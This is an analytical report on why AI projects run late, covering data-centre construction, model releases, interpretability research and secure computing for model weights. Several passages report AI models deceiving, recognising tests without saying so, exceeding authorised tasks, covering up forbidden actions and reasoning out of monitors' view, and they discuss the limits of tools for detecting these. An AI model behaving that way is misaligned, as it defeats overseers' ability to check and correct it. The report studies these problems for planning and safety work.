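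Delays to individual projects range from weeks to years. Fermi, a Texas developer, gave up its target of about 1.1 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) cites an estimate that Fermi's first buildings would open about a year late even if it signed a main tenant immediately. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) attributes that project's delay to a problem with the utility. The site would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) describes a possible delay of weeks or months.

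Even the size of a delay is hard to establish from outside. Oracle told investors in June that customers would have capacity in the first half of 2027 at a New Mexico campus that will serve OpenAI. SemiAnalysis expected no power there until 2029. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle sent the notice in September over energy delays. Such a notice warns that events beyond a company's control may keep it from meeting a contract. Oracle kept its opening date, but Epoch's November ranking puts the campus's completion in 2028.

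Meanwhile, total data center capacity in the main North American markets rose by more than half, from 6.9 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

### Novelty or shortage

Much of this delay has little to do with new engineering. Ansar and colleagues report that power transformers, which buyers once obtained in weeks, now take two to three years to arrive, and that some finished halls stand idle for months waiting for one. Electricians are scarce where several large sites are going up at once. Councils and residents have slowed or stopped other projects. An exact copy of last year's data centre would meet all of these problems, because they come from the whole industry building similar sites at the same time.

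A project can be novel in two ways. The first is that its developer is inexperienced. Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree about almost everything else, but both find that newer developers run latest. One example is the New Jersey data centre that DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States, and in March 2025 it promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late suppliers added two months. The shell then went up very quickly, but fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 megawatts were complete after 10 or 11 months.

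That is an overrun of 150% to 175%, on a building that SemiAnalysis calls very fast by the industry's standards. The same work would have finished early if the developer had promised the usual 12 to 18 months. The RAND plants that owners had rushed may have run late for the same reason.

Power supply is another source of novelty, because builders who can't get a grid connection turn to arrangements that few people have tried at this scale. One New Mexico project planned two private gas-fired grids on its site, each emitting just under the pollution limit that triggers a stricter permit. The state's environment department doubted that either would stay under the limit. In April 2026 the applicant withdrew the turbines and proposed fuel cells instead. These need the same gas, and the new design was delayed when the state refused to let the only pipeline cross public land and federal regulators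 then opened a full review.

Patrizio reports that sites with at least some on-site power generation account for fewer than a tenth of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Even if the halls are copies, the largest campuses increasingly depend on power stations, which their owners have never run before.

### A new chip generation

The design of the chips inside the halls soon changes. Nvidia, the main supplier, told investors in May 2024 that shipments of its Blackwell generation would ramp up in the quarter ending that October. In August it said it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, because too many chips were coming out faulty. The ramp moved to the following quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later acknowledged a design flaw and said the fault was entirely Nvidia's.

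Three months is a short delay, but every buyer of the chip shared it, as the four Chinese AP1000s shared their faulty coolant pumps. It also affected the buildings, because Blackwell's densest servers need liquid cooling, which many older halls lack. Core Scientific, which was converting a site in Denton, Texas, for the cloud firm CoreWeave, told investors that the redesign of Nvidia's GB200, a server built on Blackwell chips, had forced it to redesign its own infrastructure. It had planned to begin delivery by mid-2025, and then promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts across several sites by the end of the year. Epoch puts Denton at 67 megawatts on that date. Permits and weather also contributed, and SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer did too, so it is unclear how much of the delay at Denton was due to the chip.

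By NETL's rule for power plants, a new part this important makes a mature design first-of-a-kind again. A data centre owner could avoid the risk by ordering last year's chip, but few do, because new chips account for a good part of the growth in computing capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year), while the record for power had doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year). On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of the growth in computing capacity came from more computation per megawatt, which replication would not have provided.

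### Models that slipped and models held back

Evidence on models is thinner because laboratories seldom publish planned release dates. Most of the known dates come from leaks, and late models are more newsworthy than punctual ones. An average overrun calculated from these cases would therefore be worthless, but they still show what can go wrong.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was behind schedule. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had expected it around the middle of that year. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs and met new problems each time. It released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In May 2025 the Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release of Behemoth, its largest model, from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

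Both companies were applying a known method with more computation, as the replication argument recommends. Neither delay contradicts the scaling law, which describes prediction error. The companies had promised improvements that customers would notice, and a developer can't infer those from the law. The chemical plants RAND studied had a similar gap between being finished and working as intended.

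OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

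Whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra counts as an overrun depends on what OpenAI had promised. A project overruns when it needs more time than planned to reach its goal. In a deliberate delay, the owner could go ahead but chooses to wait, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra existed and worked, so if the goal was a more capable model, OpenAI met it and then chose not to release the model. If the goal was a model that met the company's own standards, the project failed and, like V.C. Summer, would be missing from a database of finished projects. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as its replacement, customers waited only a month or so longer.

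The second description is better because OpenAI set its standards before it ran the tests, and a nuclear plant that fails its safety tests is late even if its turbine works. The part of the project that resembled repetition produced a model on time, but problems with making the model behave as intended, which nobody knows how to do reliably, stopped the release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If so, capability work will look on time only when it is measured up to the end of training.

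### A steady trend from late projects

The record for power doubled every ten months even though most of the sites behind it seem to have run late. One reason is that setting a record takes only one site, so an industry with many competing projects can meet a date that most of them miss. If five companies are each building a record-setting site, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. A spacecraft, by contrast, must wait for its slowest instrument.

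The record has passed from Google to xAI to Amazon and back to xAI. In October 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle site was due to retake it. The calculation assumes that the sites are late for separate reasons, so it would not hold if a national shortage of transformers or a flaw in chips they all use delayed them all at once.

A steady trend can also run late. If every site opened four months after its planned date, the record would still double every ten months, but at any given moment it would be about 24% lower than planned (2^(−4/10) = 0.76). People who cite the doubling time as proof that scaling runs on schedule have no planned curve to compare it with, because nobody announced one in advance.

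Growth has also been less steady than its doubling time suggests. The record rose 45% in the three months to March 2026, when New Carlisle reached 910 megawatts. It then rose only 14% in the seven months to October, compared with about 62% on trend.

Growth is slower still in Epoch's projections from the sites now under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is projected to reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. That is 2.4 times the June 2026 record, 23 months later, or one doubling every 18 months. Companies may still announce a site that opens sooner, as xAI did with Colossus 2, but they have less and less time to build one. The projected dates are also plans, and most of the sites Epoch forecast in 2025 missed theirs.

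A forecast of when any company will have a two-gigawatt data centre should therefore start with the trend and then be checked against the sites under construction. A tenant waiting for space in a particular building needs the record of individual sites, in which a quarter of the 2025 openings were late, and should ask whether the developer has built a data centre before and where the electricity will come from.

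## Interpretability: dated goals and what was delivered

The alignment tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra examine how a model behaves. Interpretability researchers try to find out what it computes internally. This is harder because developers choose a model's general structure and training data, but training then sets billions of numbers whose individual roles no one specified. Behavioural tests can mislead because a model that has learned to deceive could pass them. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

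A developer could rely on an interpretability tool in a safety decision, such as whether to release a model, only if it knew how often the tool misses serious problems. Otherwise a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the tool is poor. False alarms also have to be rare, because a developer that gets a warning about every model will stop acting on the warnings. Both error rates have to hold for the model under test, which is usually newer and more capable than the models researchers used to measure those rates. These requirements are hard to meet. If a tool finds all 20 problems that researchers planted in test models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), even for problems of the same kind.

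### Two goals for 2027

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an April 2025 essay, he said the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also gave a slower forecast, writing that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

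If both statements describe the same result and "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the goal allowed 32 months and the bet allows 60 to 120, so Amodei's own forecast implies an overrun of 88% to 275%. That estimate is probably too high, because detecting most problems may be easier than meeting the standard in the bet, and teams usually set goals they hope to meet, while someone making a strong bet leaves a margin. Still, the essay doesn't explain how the two dates fit together, and anyone whose plans depend on the tool would be safer using the later one.

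OpenAI set the other goal in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Automated interpretability was part of the plan. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four-year plan.

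Like the reactors at V.C. Summer, Superalignment has no final duration. It is weak evidence of how long the problem would have taken, because the team did not get its main resource. It is better evidence of the risk that a company will abandon a research goal. A half-built wind farm has lenders and customers who lose money if the owner stops, which gives the owner a reason to carry on. A research goal has no such lenders or customers, so a company can drop it more easily.

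### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's work is a better test of the technical difficulty, although the company set no public date. Its interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders, which were among the field's main tools in 2025.

They were a response to an obstacle that had held up Anthropic's researchers for some time. A language model is built from simple units called neurons, and the researchers found that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by rewriting the model's activity as a sum:

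x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

x is the list of numbers inside the model at one point while it reads a piece of text. Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this text. Researchers train the autoencoder so that the sum comes close to x while nearly all the f's are zero. They then label a feature by looking at the passages in which it is active. One feature in a Claude model represented music that expresses discontent.

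Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. The billion is a guess that nobody can check in a real model.

The training procedure is also a weak guarantee of quality, because it rewards closely matching the model's activations with few features, whether or not the model itself uses those features. The total number of features in a real model is unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model, but they make it possible to count the features an autoencoder missed.

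Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more practical test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise found that simple methods matched autoencoders at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data.

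A probe needs labelled examples, so a developer can train one only for a problem it already knows about. An autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. The comparison with probes is therefore less damaging to autoencoders than the 9% result, which bears directly on whether they can be trusted to reveal the unexpected.

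By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved away from its goal of reverse-engineering models, which means fully working out the mechanisms inside them. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it now picks specific safety problems, tries to solve them directly, and checks its progress by experiment.

### The tools in late 2026

Anthropic's newer tools don't need the list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model as a pair. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second must reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry the information in the numbers.

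Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

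One weakness is that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods. These checks are good evidence that the reported findings were real, but they can't reveal problems the tool failed to describe.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied single neurons, an approach the field had largely abandoned. They chose neurons by what made them fire and what the neurons added to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had retrained. The most useful result for a safety decision is probably that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested,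 which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The return to neurons shows that the field is still choosing its basic unit of analysis, which makes it like a chemical plant whose first step is new. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were hard to interpret, and Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret than that earlier work assumed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be more legible than researchers had thought. Other researchers' reactions ranged from praise to scepticism, according to Newsroom America. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the work interested Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, enough to come up in talks about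 buying Goodfire or working with it.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team announced a change much like Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This doesn't mean that Anthropic has given up its 2027 goal of detecting most problems, which was always a smaller aim than full understanding. Monitoring models for hidden misbehaviour is closer to that goal than a complete list of features would be.

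One of the reasons for the change also makes the goal harder to reach, though. Developers currently catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out, interpretability tools have to catch more problems, so the project's requirements grow while it is under way.

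### The proven and unproven parts

Planners can judge how new this work is as they would for a plant, by asking whether a smaller version works, whether anyone can measure success, and which steps nobody has yet completed. The answers differ a great deal between parts of the goal.

| Part of the work | Does a version of it work? | Can anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a known tool on a new model | Yes, on models of many sizes | Yes, by the accuracy of the reconstruction |
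| Detecting a problem that someone has already defined | Yes, with simple probes | Yes, on labelled examples |
| Finding a problem that researchers planted | Yes, in audits of test models | Yes, because they know the answer |
| Finding a problem that arose in ordinary training | In individual cases | Only for the problems found |
| Showing that no important problem was missed | No | Not yet |

The first two parts of the goal are close to routine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool on three Claude models, from the small Haiku 3.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6, and released the code. A team doing the same for the next model can forecast its schedule from its own record, allowing for differences in the new model. Most of the uncertainty about when the whole goal will be met comes from the last two parts.

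Audits of models with planted flaws serve a similar purpose in interpretability to pilot plants in engineering. In the audit Amodei describes, a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But the essay doesn't compare teams with and without the tools, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

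Testing on planted flaws is a bit like the plastics recycler's testing on simulated waste, before real waste turned out to contain chewing gum. Researchers plant the flaws they can think of, using methods they understand, but a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread through the model differently. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Developers now have some real flaws to study. Lindsey's list for 2026 includes cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These cases make a better test, but investigators knew something had gone wrong before they looked inside the model. A tool for release decisions has to work without that knowledge.

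The last row of the table is the hardest because "most model problems" is a fraction with an unknown denominator. Biologists have a method for a similar difficulty, counting the fish in a lake, and auditors could borrow it. Two teams search the same model independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total:

Total problems ≈ (number found by team A × number found by team B) / number found by both

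If team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Between them the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate holds only if a problem that one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but teams with the same tools will tend to miss the same problems. If the model had ten more flaws that no existing tool can detect, the teams' findings would not change and the estimate would still be 20.

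So Anthropic could improve its tools greatly during 2027 and still be unable to show that it had met its goal. A narrower goal would be a weaker promise, but it would be possible to check. For example, Anthropic could aim for a tool that finds 90% of the flaws planted by an outside group that doesn't disclose its methods.

### A research goal in a dated plan

A researcher might object that interpretability research can't have a schedule overrun because it isn't a project with a planned duration and a defined end. Good researchers change their goals when the evidence changes, as the Google DeepMind team did after its results with autoencoders, and it would be unreasonable to count that as a delay. Even a plant with half its equations missing has an agreed purpose, while interpretability researchers don't yet know what form a solution would take.

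This is mostly right, and it is a good reason not to calculate a precise overrun for interpretability, but the problem remains for anyone whose dates depend on the research. Amodei expects that "brain scans" of models will probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable systems. He also writes that AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The gap that matters is between the date a developer needs the tool and the date it works. If the tool arrives between 2030 and 2035, that gap is three to nine years. It could be smaller, since 2026 and 2027 were the earliest dates Amodei thought plausible.

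Amodei proposes something like a schedule margin to cover the gap. Export controls on advanced chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, and they could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before they build the most powerful systems, though even a full two years would not cover a three-year gap.

A spacecraft can't launch until its slowest instrument is ready, but nothing physically prevents a company from releasing a model without examining its internals. If interpretability runs late, the release may go ahead on time with weaker evidence that the model is safe, and the delay will not appear in anyone's schedule.

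A developer could copy NASA's practice of maturing the technology before setting a date. It could make the release of its strongest models conditional on a particular test result without promising when that result will come, and still set dates for routine work, such as training its monitoring tools on each new model. The 6-to-18-month horizon Anthropic's team has adopted suits this approach better than a goal for the whole field, because each piece of work is small enough for the team to see fairly soon whether it has failed.

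### Faster where answers can be checked

Past research may be a poor guide to the pace of interpretability if AI now does much of the work. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

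The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Some acceleration seems likely, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

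Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. It is harder to apply where nobody can define success precisely. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes a METR test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of them useful. This bears directly on interpretability, which also needs a new test, one that would show whether a tool had overlooked something.

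Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Their results are early, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. Narayanan concedes that AI could soon overcome limits such as poor judgement, but expects people to remain the bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to specify.

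Benchmarks also seem to overstate the length of tasks AI can complete inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A planner who relied on the benchmark trend would hand over far too much of a research plan to AI.

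The effect on a schedule depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone:

New duration = old duration × (s / k + 1 − s)

If half of a 36-month interpretability plan is well-specified work, such as writing code and training tools, doubling the speed of that work cuts the plan to 27 months. Even if that work took no time, 18 months would remain. Kwa similarly argues that the faster coding Anthropic reports need not speed up research by as much when other work is the bottleneck. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

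The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because faster routine work can also help with the open-ended part. Researchers who can train a tool in a day instead of a month can try many more ideas and lose less time on the bad ones. AI also already does some of the interpretive work. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent pick out neurons, and agents carried out the audits on the benchmark for natural language autoencoders.

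But AI assistance also brings forward the date when developers need the tool. Suppose they expect a model that needs a brain scan to arrive in 24 months and the tool to arrive in 36, a 12-month gap. If AI halves the time to the model and cuts the time to the tool to 27 months, both arrive sooner but the gap grows to 15 months.

AI can speed up some of the open-ended work if researchers turn it into a benchmark with known answers, such as audits of planted flaws. AI agents can attempt thousands of these audits, and developers can train them on the results, so scores could rise quickly. The agents would be getting better at finding the kinds of flaws that researchers know how to plant. To learn whether they were also getting better at finding other kinds, someone would have to compare their scores with flaws found later in released models. That check could go only as fast as people discover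 those flaws.

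## Secure computing for AI: proven parts, unproven whole

Engineers who want to keep spies from copying an AI model know far more about their goal than interpretability researchers do, because governments have guarded secrets in isolated buildings for decades. Most of the defences they would use already work somewhere, but nobody has yet combined them around a computer that trains the most capable models. A planner therefore has to decide whether to treat such a site as a copy of existing ones or as a first attempt.

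### What needs protecting, and from whom

The main asset to protect is a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focuses on them because a thief who has them can avoid nearly all the cost of developing the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND put the computing cost of using a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments, or under $7 per million words.

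Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. In 2024 the largest models took up a terabyte or more. RAND describes a server whose only outgoing channel carries 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. RAND advises planners to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, but even a tenth of a terabyte would take about 28 years.

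RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques behind better models, which are harder to confine than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories. An employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its lead.

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

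| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login for staff |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, never on personal computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Four layers, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
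| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers, and an isolated network or special device for the weights |

A layer is independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, so some laboratories may have missed even the SL2 storage rule as recently as 2025.

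The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The figure of eight layers is an informed judgement, so a company could build everything on the list without knowing whether the list was right.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the measures might take years, without saying how many. Nevo, the report's lead author, later called for a national programme over two to three years in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026),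 is the most detailed plan so far and assumes an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. All of these timelines are inside-view estimates, because people set them as goals by looking at the work ahead.

### Five components

Governments use isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, for classified work. According to Fudan University researchers, Claude became the first frontier model authorised for classified American networks in July 2025. That sets a precedent for using a finished model, but training one moves far more data between chips and sometimes between sites. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in enclaves inside a larger isolated network, confine each enclave to one building, and cap the rate at which data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

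Companies that split a training run between sites may find this unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. If that fails, a company will need one site large enough for the whole run, and finding land and power for it accounts for much of this component's lead time.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. RAND proposed a version that would hold a whole model and allow only queries and limited further training. A common type of key has 4,096 bits, and a terabyte of weights is about two billion times as large. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and basic design questions were open, such as how the devices would synchronize their copies of the weights during training. That puts the design at roughly technology readiness level 2, too early to derive a schedule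 margin from the NASA record.

A company would need the device, or something like it, to serve the public, because a fully isolated network can't answer customers' queries. Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of this problem by limiting their isolated network to research, training and internal use. Their main use case is a laboratory whose models are close to automating AI research. The narrower scope makes the project easier to deliver, but a company that also sells access to the same model would need another way to protect the copies that serve customers.

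Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the best next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips and did not protect them from someone with physical access. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that chip makers still excluded physical attacks from their security claims. A research design called Ascend-CC does not depend on the main processor, but it is not a commercial product.

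The lead time depends on the chip makers' design cycle. Security features take years to develop and have to be in a chip's final design before it goes to the factory. A laboratory that asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

Governments routinely vet staff, but private employers can't see the records that government investigators use. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of sensitivity. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected area unescorted, always in pairs, and the company would screen them again every 13 months. They call this the strongest approximation of government vetting that a private company can manage, and leave open whether it is enough. If it isn't, the lead time includes getting new legal authority, which no project manager controls. Nevo points to American nuclear regulation as a precedent.

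RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people to vet. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others called that limit unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how fast data can leave, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Much of today's debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, so the tools that researchers need to make models safer would have to change.

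Trusted supply chains are the least uniform component. Governments already vet suppliers, and a company can copy their contracts and inspections. Software is harder to vet. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail the strict review that SL4 requires because they depend on so much outside code, and securing or replacing them would take a very large effort.

Training data is also part of the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material meant to corrupt a model. They say that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated adversary, and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. This part of the site, like much of interpretability, therefore has no construction schedule to estimate.

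### A familiar kind of site or a first attempt

The argument for treating the site as familiar is that its builders would start from long-used rules. The draft standard borrows its construction rules from those that American intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. These cover continuous walls, floors and ceilings, doors that admit one person at a time, and shielding against stray electromagnetic signals. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft list of controls, starts from the standard for cloud companies that handle secret American defence data. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, that builds on experience with supercomputers. If the work mostly consists of applying these rules, classified data centres are the right reference class. However, governments have little reason to publish planned and actual dates for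 these centres, so a planner may have no figures to use.

One argument for treating secure computing for AI as first-of-a-kind is the volume of data. Security teams often catch intruders by inspecting traffic, but the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, warns that methods that work in ordinary companies may be infeasible at the rates AI systems need. Shutting down to contain a suspected intrusion also costs more when it leaves a vast number of chips idle.

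Governments have long run such sites, which shows that they can be built and staffed. This record is weaker evidence that the sites keep out the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, since RAND lists American intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

The parts also have to work together. Chemical plants that joined proven steps for the first time took longer to start up, and in secure AI computing some of the parts are unproven too. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined state. A site that did only one of these would be much easier to build.

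This makes first-of-a-kind the better label for the whole site, although a planner can still use past projects to forecast how long the fences, guards and shielded walls will take. The largest schedule allowance should go to chip features, software and getting everything to work together.

Stolen model weights are also harder to detect than a production shortfall at a pioneer chemical plant, which the owner can measure. A site that has lost its weights may look exactly like one that hasn't, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. A builder could therefore finish on time, pass an inspection, and still fall short of SL5 for reasons nobody would see. The closest equivalent to a plant's start-up test is an attack by a friendly expert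 team, which Nevo recommends that American agencies run every quarter against strategically important systems.

Nevo would also build small pilot sites before any full-scale one. This is sound practice for a new combination of parts, but it makes the two-to-three-year target harder to meet. The chemical industry's integrated pilot plants took 29 months on average, and Epoch's shortest build time for a gigawatt data centre was about 12 months, which makes about 41 months if one follows the other. This total is a rough check rather than a forecast, because a small computing site should take less time to build than a chemical pilot plant. The pilots would run finished models but not pretrain new ones, so the heaviest data flows would go untested until the full site opened.

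### What Anthropic promised and did

Anthropic has the longest public record of security commitments tied to model capability. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required protection to match a model's capability, instead of setting dates, and called each level of protection an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic describes ASL-2 security as protection against opportunistic theft and ASL-3 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. These correspond roughly to SL2 and SL3.

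According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on ASL-3 before any of its models required it. The standard took effect on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because the company had not yet decided whether the model needed it. It was therefore on time, since it only had to be in place once a model required it. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the measures included limits on outbound traffic to stop anyone taking the whole set of weights.

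Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the scope of ASL-3 security. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called the revision minor. AI for Less Suffering reproduces a footnote to the ASL-3 announcement that also puts most state attackers out of scope. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so after the change ASL-3 required less protection against them than SL3.

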